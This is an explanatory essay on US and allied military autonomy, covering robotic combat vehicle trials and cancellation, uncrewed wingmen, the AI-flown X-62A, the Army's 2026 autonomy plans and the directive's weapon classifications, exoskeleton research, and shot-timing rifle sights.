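The experiment took place at Fort Carson, Colorado, in the summer of 2020, with two control vehicles and four old M113 troop carriers converted into robots. Soldiers liked a map that showed where the robots were. Roque's *US Army soldiers wrap up first robotic combat vehicle experiment* reports that the software that helped them recognise targets worked only while the robot was standing still, and that the weapon mounts needed to be steadier on rough ground. The Russians had much the same problems in Syria.

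The robots could operate 1 to 2 km from their controllers on flat ground, but woods and buildings made that harder. Many anti-tank missiles can fly farther than 2 km, so the soldiers in the control vehicle were safer than scouts out in front but still at risk.

Remote drivers also had much less information than a crew on board. Wallace said that a puddle seen through the robot's cameras could be two inches deep or as deep as the Mariana Trench (Army Times, *Army’s 4th ID runs robot wingmen on scouting maneuvers*, 2020). Someone driving a Humvee can feel soft sand or a steep slope and change gear, whereas a remote driver sees only a picture. In later firing exercises, one soldier asked for a way to look downward on slopes, and another said the pace of working with all-round cameras made the robots hard to operate (U.S. Army, *Robotic combat vehicles display next-gen features in live-fire exercises*).

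After the 2020 experiment, the Army concluded that the idea would work only once a dedicated data link, stabilised sensors and weapons, and the robots' ability to move by themselves had matured. The U.S. Army's *1-7 Cav support Army senior leaders with robotic vehicles' decision-making* adds that two people could shoot, move and communicate, but needed technology to reduce their mental load during long operations.

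DVIDS's *Army advances human-machine integration tests to enhance, fight with combat units* (2024) reports that a cavalry unit again used two control vehicles for four robots in July 2024, found that it needed a third, and returned with three in September. If each vehicle had carried six people, as originally planned, the unit would have used 18 soldiers for four robots. A year later, Lt. Gen. Robert Rasch, who ran the Army's office for rapid development, was still looking for a way to use fewer than four operators per robot. He wanted one operator for four robots, according to Breaking Defense's *Army negotiating contract for autonomy software for robotic initiative* (2025), which would be a sixteenfold improvement.

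Most of that improvement would have to come from software that can drive cross-country, which is harder than driving on roads. Maj. Gen. Glenn Dean, then in charge of the Army's ground combat vehicles, said after a 2024 assessment that industry was "nowhere near where people think". The assessment used trails and unimproved roads, not open country.

### How the programme ended

The Army had planned three robots: an expendable light one, a more durable medium one, and a heavy one as durable as a crewed tank. By 2024 it had reduced these to one design with a common chassis, and intended to equip the first unit in fiscal 2028, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Army's Robotic Combat Vehicle (RCV) Program* (2025). In March 2025 companies heard that Textron's Ripsaw 3 had won the competition. Two months later Dean told his staff that development would stop. An Army source said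 the service did not want to commit to one company and "pay almost $3 million per copy" (Breaking Defense's *Army to cancel planned Robotic Combat Vehicle award, pause howitzer competition*).

Cost matters more for a robot than for a tank because the Army sends a robot first so that it can lose it, and few commanders would treat a $3 million vehicle as expendable. In August 2025 the Army asked companies for a successor costing no more than $650,000 each, according to Breaking Defense's *Army moving out with cheaper Robotic Combat Vehicle competition* (2025).

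It also moved some of the effort from building robots to fitting self-driving software to vehicles that soldiers already use. Military Times' *Army picks 3 startups to fast-track self-driving squad vehicle* (2025) describes contracts worth $15.5 million for Overland AI, Forterra and Scout AI to put such systems on the Infantry Squad Vehicle, a light open truck. Soldiers are due to try prototypes in May 2026. The systems make the truck optionally crewed. As long as it carries no weapon, the directive doesn't apply, and the Army can automate the driving as far as the software allows.

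Research on robots led from a crewed vehicle has continued. In an Army Research Laboratory study from September 2026, 13 soldiers ran a control vehicle, two robotic combat vehicles, an aircraft and several launched drones against opponents controlled by people. Military Times reports that the soldiers coordinated well over two weeks and that their ratings of their own workload stayed stable as the missions got more complex. The study was a simulation, so they didn't have to deal with real terrain, and 13 people is still a lot for two ground robots, even with the aircraft and drones.

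### Unmanned wingmen

Air forces want something similar for fighter pilots. The US Air Force is building uncrewed jets, called Collaborative Combat Aircraft, to accompany crewed fighters. They will carry extra sensors and missiles and take some of the risk. Two competing designs, from General Atomics and Anduril, first flew in 2025.

Flying is easier to automate than driving cross-country because there are fewer obstacles in the air. An uncrewed wingman has to fly itself, since a pilot in combat has no attention to spare for steering another jet. The pilot gives the wingman a task, such as searching an area or flying ahead, and its software carries it out. The Air Force has said that a person will make any decision to use lethal force.

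That person can be someone other than the pilot of the lead fighter. In December 2025 an Australian MQ-28 Ghost Bat, an uncrewed jet built by Boeing, shot down a target drone with a radar-guided missile. A crewed F/A-18F flew with it and supplied targeting data, but the crew of an E-7A, a radar aircraft, supervised the Ghost Bat and authorised the shot. They could concentrate on the decision because they were not flying a fighter, but this arrangement adds another radio link that an enemy can jam.

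The wingman counts as having a human in the loop if it is ordered to shoot one particular jet, but not if it is ordered to attack any bomber in an area.

"Protect me" is harder to classify. A wingman that automatically shot down missiles aimed at the lead fighter would probably count as networked defence, and so be exempt from senior review, as long as somebody supervised it. An approaching enemy fighter is also materiel, but deciding whether it is making an urgent attack or only flying nearby requires the kind of judgment that the crew of the Vincennes got wrong.

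If the pilot leading an uncrewed wingman dies, the wingman loses both its supervisor and the person it was protecting. Its makers therefore have to program what it does next, as they do for a drone whose link fails.

### The X-62A

Software has also flown aircraft with people aboard. The X-62A is a modified two-seat F-16 that the US Air Force Test Pilot School uses for research. From December 2022, a team working with DARPA let AI fly it, and over 21 test flights they changed more than 100,000 lines of its flight software. In September 2023 it flew mock dogfights against a crewed F-16, and the two aircraft came within 2,000 feet (610 metres) of each other at 1,200 miles per hour.

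Safety pilots sat in the X-62A throughout and could switch off the AI at any time, but did not need to during the dogfights. If 1,200 miles per hour was the jets' closing speed, the pilots had little more than a second to prevent a collision when the jets were nearest each other, so they had to recognise a dangerous manoeuvre as it began. Experienced test pilots may be able to do this in an aircraft whose limits they know.

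These pilots were on the loop for flying. The tests did not involve live weapons, so there was no decision to kill to supervise. Frank Kendall, then the Air Force secretary, rode in the jet in May 2024, and the Associated Press reported that he came away willing to trust the AI to decide whether to launch weapons. He could see how well the AI manoeuvres in a flight of about an hour, but he could hardly learn whether it can tell an airliner from a fighter.

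In an armed version, the AI could fly while the person in the cockpit decided when to fire. That would need no radio link and would free the pilot to look at the target. But it would bring back the danger to the pilot and the weight of a seat, canopy and oxygen system, both of which uncrewed jets were meant to eliminate.

### The Army's plans from October 2026

In October 2026 the US Army published *How the Army Fights*, a guide to fighting large wars. Military Times' *Disrupt, Strike, Assault and Endure* (2026) reports that the guide calls for autonomous vehicles to carry supplies on land, in the air and along coasts, so that fewer people travel the most dangerous routes. Unarmed supply vehicles are the least controversial use of autonomy, since the directive does not cover them and the war in Ukraine has shown the need for them. The guide also states that machines can never replace soldiers'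 judgment in combat.

The Army's purchasing plans cover more than supplies. In a memo of 1 October, Acting Army Secretary Adam Telle ordered officials to prioritize autonomous artillery, combat vehicles, supply boats, obstacle-clearing machines, reconnaissance systems, and robots that work alongside crewed vehicles and aircraft. Officials are to field them by fiscal 2028, according to Military Times' *US Army to stand up command for unmanned and autonomous warfare* (2026). The memo also creates the Futures and Autonomous Systems Command, which is separate from the Pentagon-wide Autonomous Warfare Command. The Army command's formations will include autonomous tanks (Military Times' *LaNeve to industry* (2026)).

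The Army's corps will test the ideas first. MeriTalk's *Army Taps Futures Command for Autonomy Overhaul, Plans Corps-Level Testing* (2026) lists an autonomous armoured reconnaissance company for III Corps, an obstacle-clearing company for V Corps and an artillery battery for I Corps. The Eighth Army will let attack helicopter pilots control drones' sensors directly to find targets beyond the horizon. The decision to attack stays with the helicopter crew, who can see the target through the drone's camera while staying out of the target's range.

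"Autonomous" in these plans could refer to driving, shooting or both. A tank that drives itself but waits for someone to approve each shot is semi-autonomous, and its main obstacles are the ditches and radio links that caused problems for the earlier robots. A tank that picks its own targets on the attack would have to pass the senior review twice, or get a waiver, before fiscal 2028 ends in September 2028.

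For now, the Army's trials lean toward the cautious reading. Soldiers at Fort Bragg recently tested self-driving trucks, drone swarms and mine-clearing robots together to get through an obstacle. The experiment included an anti-drone turret, and a person had to authorise the use of its weapon. The Army chose this even though a supervised turret that fired at drones by itself could probably have been exempt from senior review.

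## Exoskeletons and aids that leave the soldier in control

Some machines help soldiers on the battlefield without making any decisions about force. An exoskeleton is a frame or suit that supports the wearer's limbs or adds force to their movements. The wearer is still at the scene, sees the target directly and needs no radio link to fire. Some rifle sights control only the moment of the shot and leave the choice of target to the soldier.

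### How an exoskeleton follows its wearer

The simplest exoskeletons have no motors. Euro-Defence's *Bundeswehr tests exoskeletons* (2023) describes a German model made of straps, springs and rods that connect the torso to the thighs. When the wearer lifts something from a stooped position, the exoskeleton pulls the upper body back up, which relieves the lower back.

A powered exoskeleton has to match its push to what the wearer is doing. It repeats the same steps many times a second:

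1. Sensors measure the angle of a joint, the speed of a limb or the pressure under a foot. Some experimental devices also pick up the electrical signals in the wearer's muscles.
2. Software infers which movement the wearer is making and how far along it is.
3. A motor, sometimes working through a spring, adds force at the joint.
4. The wearer feels the push and goes along with it or resists, which changes what the sensors measure next.

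The hardest step is inferring the movement. A simple method for an ankle device is to divide the time since the heel last hit the ground by the average duration of recent strides. If strides have been taking 1.1 seconds, then 0.55 seconds after the heel lands the wearer is halfway through the stride and about to push off, so the motor helps the calf. This works well on a steady march. But if the soldier slows to climb over a wall and the stride takes 1.4 seconds, the motor still pushes after 0.55 seconds, when the stride is only 39 per cent complete, and the soldier briefly has to work against it.

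The US Army has studied the ExoBoot, a powered ankle device made by Dephy. Coffee or Die reports that the boot's internal computer and mechanical sensors determine how and when to help, so the wearer gives no commands. An Army researcher quoted in Nextgov's *Army Researchers Examine Soldiers’ Brain and Muscle Responses to Smart ‘ExoBoot’* (2021) said that controlling the device explicitly would take soldiers away from other critical tasks. The Army therefore recorded wearers' brain and muscle signals, hoping they could help the device adapt to the wearer.

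An exoskeleton's control loop includes a person, but it governs only movement. Exoskeleton researchers also use terms from the weapons debate in other senses. In *Optimized hip-knee-ankle exoskeleton assistance reduces the metabolic cost of walking* (2021), Franks, Song and colleagues used "human-in-the-loop optimization", in which software varies the assistance while a person walks and keeps the settings that save the most energy. In *Autonomous exoskeleton reduces metabolic cost of human walking during load carriage* (2014), Mooney, Rouse and Herr called their ankle device autonomous because it carried its own battery and motors.

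### How the directive treats a suit

An unarmed exoskeleton falls outside the directive, as a self-driving supply truck does, no matter how much AI controls its motors. Even if something a person wears does not count as a "platform", the Department of Defense separately excludes anything that is not a weapon system.

A soldier who aims and fires a rifle while wearing an exoskeleton chooses the target, even if the suit carries the rifle's weight or steadies the soldier's arms. The same is true of a gun mounted on the suit if the wearer aims it and pulls the trigger.

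If the gun found and fired at targets by itself, it would be an autonomous weapon system, even with a soldier wearing the suit. If it fired at enemy soldiers, it would normally need approval from the three senior officials. A shoulder-mounted gun that shot down incoming drones might be exempt, but only if a suit counts as a platform with personnel on board, and the directive does not define "platform". The wearer would also be a poor supervisor, since someone running for cover can hardly watch what the gun is aiming at.

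### Rifle sights that time the shot

Smart Shooter, an Israeli company, makes a rifle sight called SMASH. The soldier marks a target in the sight and squeezes the trigger. A camera tracks the target, a computer calculates where the bullet and the target will meet, and the rifle fires only when the barrel points there. TrackingPoint, a Texas company, began selling hunting rifles that worked in a similar way in about 2013. The British Army ordered 225 SMASH sights in 2023, mainly to shoot down small drones.

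Suppose a drone 150 metres away is crossing the soldier's view at 15 metres per second. A bullet that averages 800 metres per second takes about 0.19 seconds to arrive. The drone moves 2.8 metres in that time, so the soldier has to aim that far ahead of a target perhaps half a metre wide. Few people can do this reliably, but the calculation is easy for a computer that has the drone's distance and speed.

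These sights are semi-autonomous under the directive, because the soldier selects the target and the software handles only the "timing of when to fire". The soldier can also cancel the shot by letting go of the trigger.

The classification could be harder if a small software change made the sight fire at any drone that crossed the barrel's line while the soldier held the trigger. The soldier would then have chosen a type of target rather than a particular one, which points toward an autonomous weapon under the directive's definitions. But the soldier would still be pointing the rifle at a small patch of sky, a much tighter limit than most autonomous weapons have.

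The sight also does not improve the choice of target, and a soldier who mistakes a farmer for a fighter is more likely to hit the farmer when using it.

### HULC and TALOS

The US military first hoped for much more ambitious suits. In 2009 the defence company Lockheed Martin presented HULC, the Human Universal Load Carrier, a pair of powered titanium legs that it said would let a soldier carry up to 200 pounds (91 kg). The frame was supposed to transfer the pack's weight to the ground so that the soldier's legs would not have to bear it.

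Another leg exoskeleton prototype made its wearers work harder in one test. In *Effects of a lower-body exoskeleton device on metabolic cost and gait biomechanics*, Gregorczyk, Hasselquist and colleagues (2010) had nine US Army participants walk on level ground at 4.8 km/h with loads of 20, 40 and 55 kg. They measured oxygen use, which shows how much energy the body is spending. Participants used 60 per cent more oxygen per kilogram of body weight with the exoskeleton than without it.

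The exoskeleton's weight explains only part of the increase in oxygen use. When Gregorczyk and colleagues divided oxygen use by the combined mass of the participant, load and exoskeleton, the increase was still 41 per cent. The participants also walked more bent over, so the device was probably interfering with their stride. The Army never adopted HULC, though other designs may have done better.

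US Special Operations Command started a bigger project, the Tactical Assault Light Operator Suit (TALOS), in 2013, after a commando died entering a building in Afghanistan. The suit was meant to combine armour over most of the body with a powered exoskeleton, sensors and a display. In 2019 the command's head of acquisition said the prototype was not suitable for close combat. The command gave up on a complete suit and looked for uses for some of the components.

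In DVIDS's *386th Desert Innovation*, Anthony Ligouri, an engineer at the Air Force Research Laboratory, says that many military exoskeletons failed, often because they "overpromised and underperformed" or because no formal requirement existed to support buying them.

### What lighter devices save

Later researchers got better results with much lighter equipment that helped one or two joints. Mooney and colleagues tested their ankle device on seven people walking at 5.4 km/h in a 23 kg vest. The device reduced the energy they used by about 8 per cent compared with walking without it.

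Franks and colleagues report that the best earlier devices had cut the energy cost of loaded walking by up to 15 per cent compared with no device, or 22 per cent compared with the same device switched off. The second figure is less useful to an army because its baseline includes the dead weight of the switched-off exoskeleton. As a rule of thumb, they say, each extra kilogram on the waist or back raises the energy cost by about 2 per cent.

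Together, these figures give a rough idea of how much a good device helps. A soldier with a 30 kg pack uses about 60 per cent more energy than one with no pack. A device that saves 15 per cent of that total reduces the increase to 36 per cent, the same as for an 18 kg pack, so it in effect removes 12 kg from the load. That would be welcome on a long march, but MIT News' *Movement-enhancing exoskeletons may impair decision making* puts the usual load of an American soldier at 60 to 100 pounds (27 to 45 kg).

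Transferring weight to the ground is still difficult. *A Rigid-Flexible Coupled Lower Limb Exoskeleton for Enhancing Load-Bearing Ambulation* (2025) describes a device that transferred a smaller share of the load to the ground once the load reached 15 kg, possibly because its soft straps deformed.

Lifting is easier to assist than marching. Low back injuries cause more than a million lost or limited duty days a year in the US Army, according to its article *Army, academia collaborate on exoskeleton to reduce Soldier injuries*. To reduce these injuries, the Army has turned to SABER, a soft, unpowered back suit. Sandboxx's *Back-saving exosuits may someday be standard-issue gear for troops* reports that the suit weighs three pounds (1.4 kg) and that about 90 per cent of the soldiers who tried it at Fort Campbell said they did lifting jobs better with it. Their opinions are good evidence that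 soldiers would wear the suit, but weaker evidence that it prevents injuries, an effect that would take months or years to measure.

### Trials since late 2024

Most recent trials have been about moving heavy things behind the front line or at a gun position. In late 2024, soldiers at Fort Sill, Oklahoma, spent three days carrying howitzer shells of up to 104 pounds (47 kg) in commercial exoskeletons, according to SlashGear's *Is The US Military Developing Powered Exoskeletons For American Troops?*

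In January 2026 DVIDS reported on airmen who loaded cargo while wearing the Forge, a suit from Roam Robotics. The Air Force had picked air cargo handling after studying which jobs would benefit most. Early results showed productivity gains of "up to 40%", which is the best case, not the average. One airman said the suit was "not meant to give you super strength" but left him much less tired at the end of the day.

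Germany has gone furthest toward buying exoskeletons in large numbers. Militarnyi's *German Army to Adopt Exoskeletons* (2026) describes a tender for up to 2,000 sets that support the lower back and up to 500 for the shoulders, neck and arms. The German military tried exoskeletons for loads of up to 40 kg in 2022, and an engineer regiment wore prototypes while building a temporary fuel depot in 2023. According to Euro-Defence, that trial required that soldiers be able to get into and operate their vehicles without taking the exoskeleton off.

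Ukraine has tested exoskeletons closer to the fighting. In March 2026 its 7th Air Assault Corps gave leg exoskeletons to gun crews near Pokrovsk, whose members each carry 15 to 30 shells of about 50 kg a day, or 750 to 1,500 kg in total. Popular Science's *Ukraine’s military brings exoskeletons to the front line* reports that the corps claims they reduce the load on leg muscles by 30 per cent. The device is a consumer product from Hypershell that starts at $800, and the company said it does not support any military use. A charge lasts up to 10 miles (16 km), according to BGR's *Ukraine's Military Is Testing Exoskeletons*.

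Ukraine is also testing the Gyurza-1, which has no motors (Khomenko, in *Ukraine Tests “Gyurza-1” Exoskeleton to Turn Soldiers Into Load-Carrying Powerhouses*). This is probably the model that Euromaidan Press describes as taking two minutes to put on and having no electronics, so soldiers would not have to recharge it in a trench.

Edgerun's chief executive said in December that the company was close to selling Ukraine and the United States its hip device, which pushes the wearer forward "like an e-bike" (Ruitenberg, 2026, *Exoskeleton maker Edgerun close to sales to Ukraine and US, CEO says*).

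### Whether a suit slows the wearer's reactions

An exoskeleton leaves decisions to the soldier, but it could still make those decisions slower or worse if wearing it takes attention. Bequette, Norton and colleagues (2020) tested this with 12 people from the US military in *Physical and Cognitive Load Effects Due to a Powered Lower-Body Exoskeleton*.

The participants followed a researcher over an obstacle course while carrying packs of up to 80 pounds (36 kg). Each completed the course with a powered knee exoskeleton, with the same exoskeleton unpowered, and without one. Along the way, they had to press a button on a mock rifle whenever a light came on, answer radio calls, and add up the enemy counts that three leaders reported.

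With the powered exoskeleton, five of the 12 participants reacted significantly more slowly to the lights than without it. At the usual 5 per cent threshold, chance would produce less than one such result on average in a group of 12, so the effect is probably real for some people. In 2018, MIT News reported an earlier account of the same experiment that gave seven of 12, so the count seems to depend on the analysis.

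Participants kept the steadiest distance from the person ahead of them when they wore no exoskeleton, and the least steady distance when they wore the unpowered one. They also rated the whole task as more work with either version than with none. The device's weight and stiffness therefore seem to take up attention even when its motors are off.

Leia Stirling, one of the researchers, told MIT News that half a second matters little on a pavement but could matter a great deal in combat. A soldier who meets an enemy at a street corner might notice the difference, though an officer with a minute to judge an incoming missile hardly would.

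Other evidence on how much attention exoskeletons demand is mixed. Wearers interviewed for *Sensemaking, adaptation and agency in human-exoskeleton synchrony* (2023) said they had to think about walking and other simple movements. *Evaluating cognitive and physical work performance* compared two back supports for industrial workers and found no significant effect on a mental task, although wearers moved more slowly. The back supports do not push on the legs, so they may demand less attention.

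Bequette's participants had about a day to get used to the exoskeleton, and longer practice might have reduced the effect. The course also didn't test whether the wearer is less tired after several hours, which is the main expected benefit of an exoskeleton. *Current State, Needs, and Opportunities for Wearable Robots in Military Medical Rehabilitation* (2024) suggests that exoskeletons may reduce mental fatigue as well as physical strain. This could matter for judgment, since Ramos authorised fire on his own Rangers in the twentieth hour of a firefight. A better test would have soldiers march for a day, with and without a suit, and then try to tell fighters from civilians.

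### Competing with robots

With present technology, powered suits are unlikely to let soldiers keep up with robots in most kinds of fighting, though some people hope they eventually will.

Power is a serious limit. A full-body suit that draws 500 watts for eight hours needs 4 kilowatt-hours. At about 200 watt-hours per kilogram, the battery weighs 20 kg, and the motors need still more power to carry it. The light devices in the recent trials avoid this problem by providing much less assistance.

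Armour adds more weight. A plate that stops rifle bullets weighs about 2.5 kg and covers about 0.08 square metres, which works out to about 31 kg per square metre. Covering a whole body of 1.8 square metres would take about 56 kg of plate, not counting the frame, motors and battery. That armour still would not stop the anti-tank warheads that small drones carry. A robot can do without most of it because its owner can accept losing the robot.

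Carrying all this also makes walking harder. The Guardian XO, a full-body powered suit from the American company Sarcos, was among the most advanced of its kind. *Human Gait During Level Walking With an Occupational Whole-Body Powered Exoskeleton: Not Yet a Walk in the Park* describes a test of a prototype by researchers independent of the company, with five people walking on level ground.

Even a perfect exoskeleton would not make its wearer see or decide faster, so an automatic defence would still react first. A sight that times the shot can help, but only after the soldier has chosen the target.

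Robots and suits compete more evenly at carrying things. Euromaidan Press' *At world's top defense exhibition in Paris, Ukraine and Sweden agree* (2026) prices MAUL, a Ukrainian ground robot that delivers ammunition and evacuates the wounded, at $22,600 to $33,900. An army could buy at least 28 of the cheapest Hypershell devices for the price of one robot, but only the robot keeps a person off a road that enemy drones are watching. The US Army also plans to test supply robots in cold conditions at Camp Ripley, Minnesota, according to Peck's *US Army to test robots for hauling supplies in the Arctic* (2026).

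Artillery crews may soon no longer have to lift ammunition. DVIDS's *75th Field Artillery Brigade Leads Continuous Transformation at Project Convergence* describes an experiment in California in which a small crew in one vehicle directed a robotic rocket launcher and a robotic resupply vehicle. The machines moved and reloaded the rockets, while the crew still made the tactical decisions. This arrangement lets a person stay in the loop without having to be strong or near the launcher.

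Suits make more sense where a soldier has to be present, such as in a house search or a trench that a wheeled robot cannot enter. Legged robots could eventually do some of that work too. The US Army held a humanoid robot competition in October, but Terrill (2026), in *US Army competition explores military uses for humanoid robots*, reports that mass production of anything like the Terminator is still a long way off.
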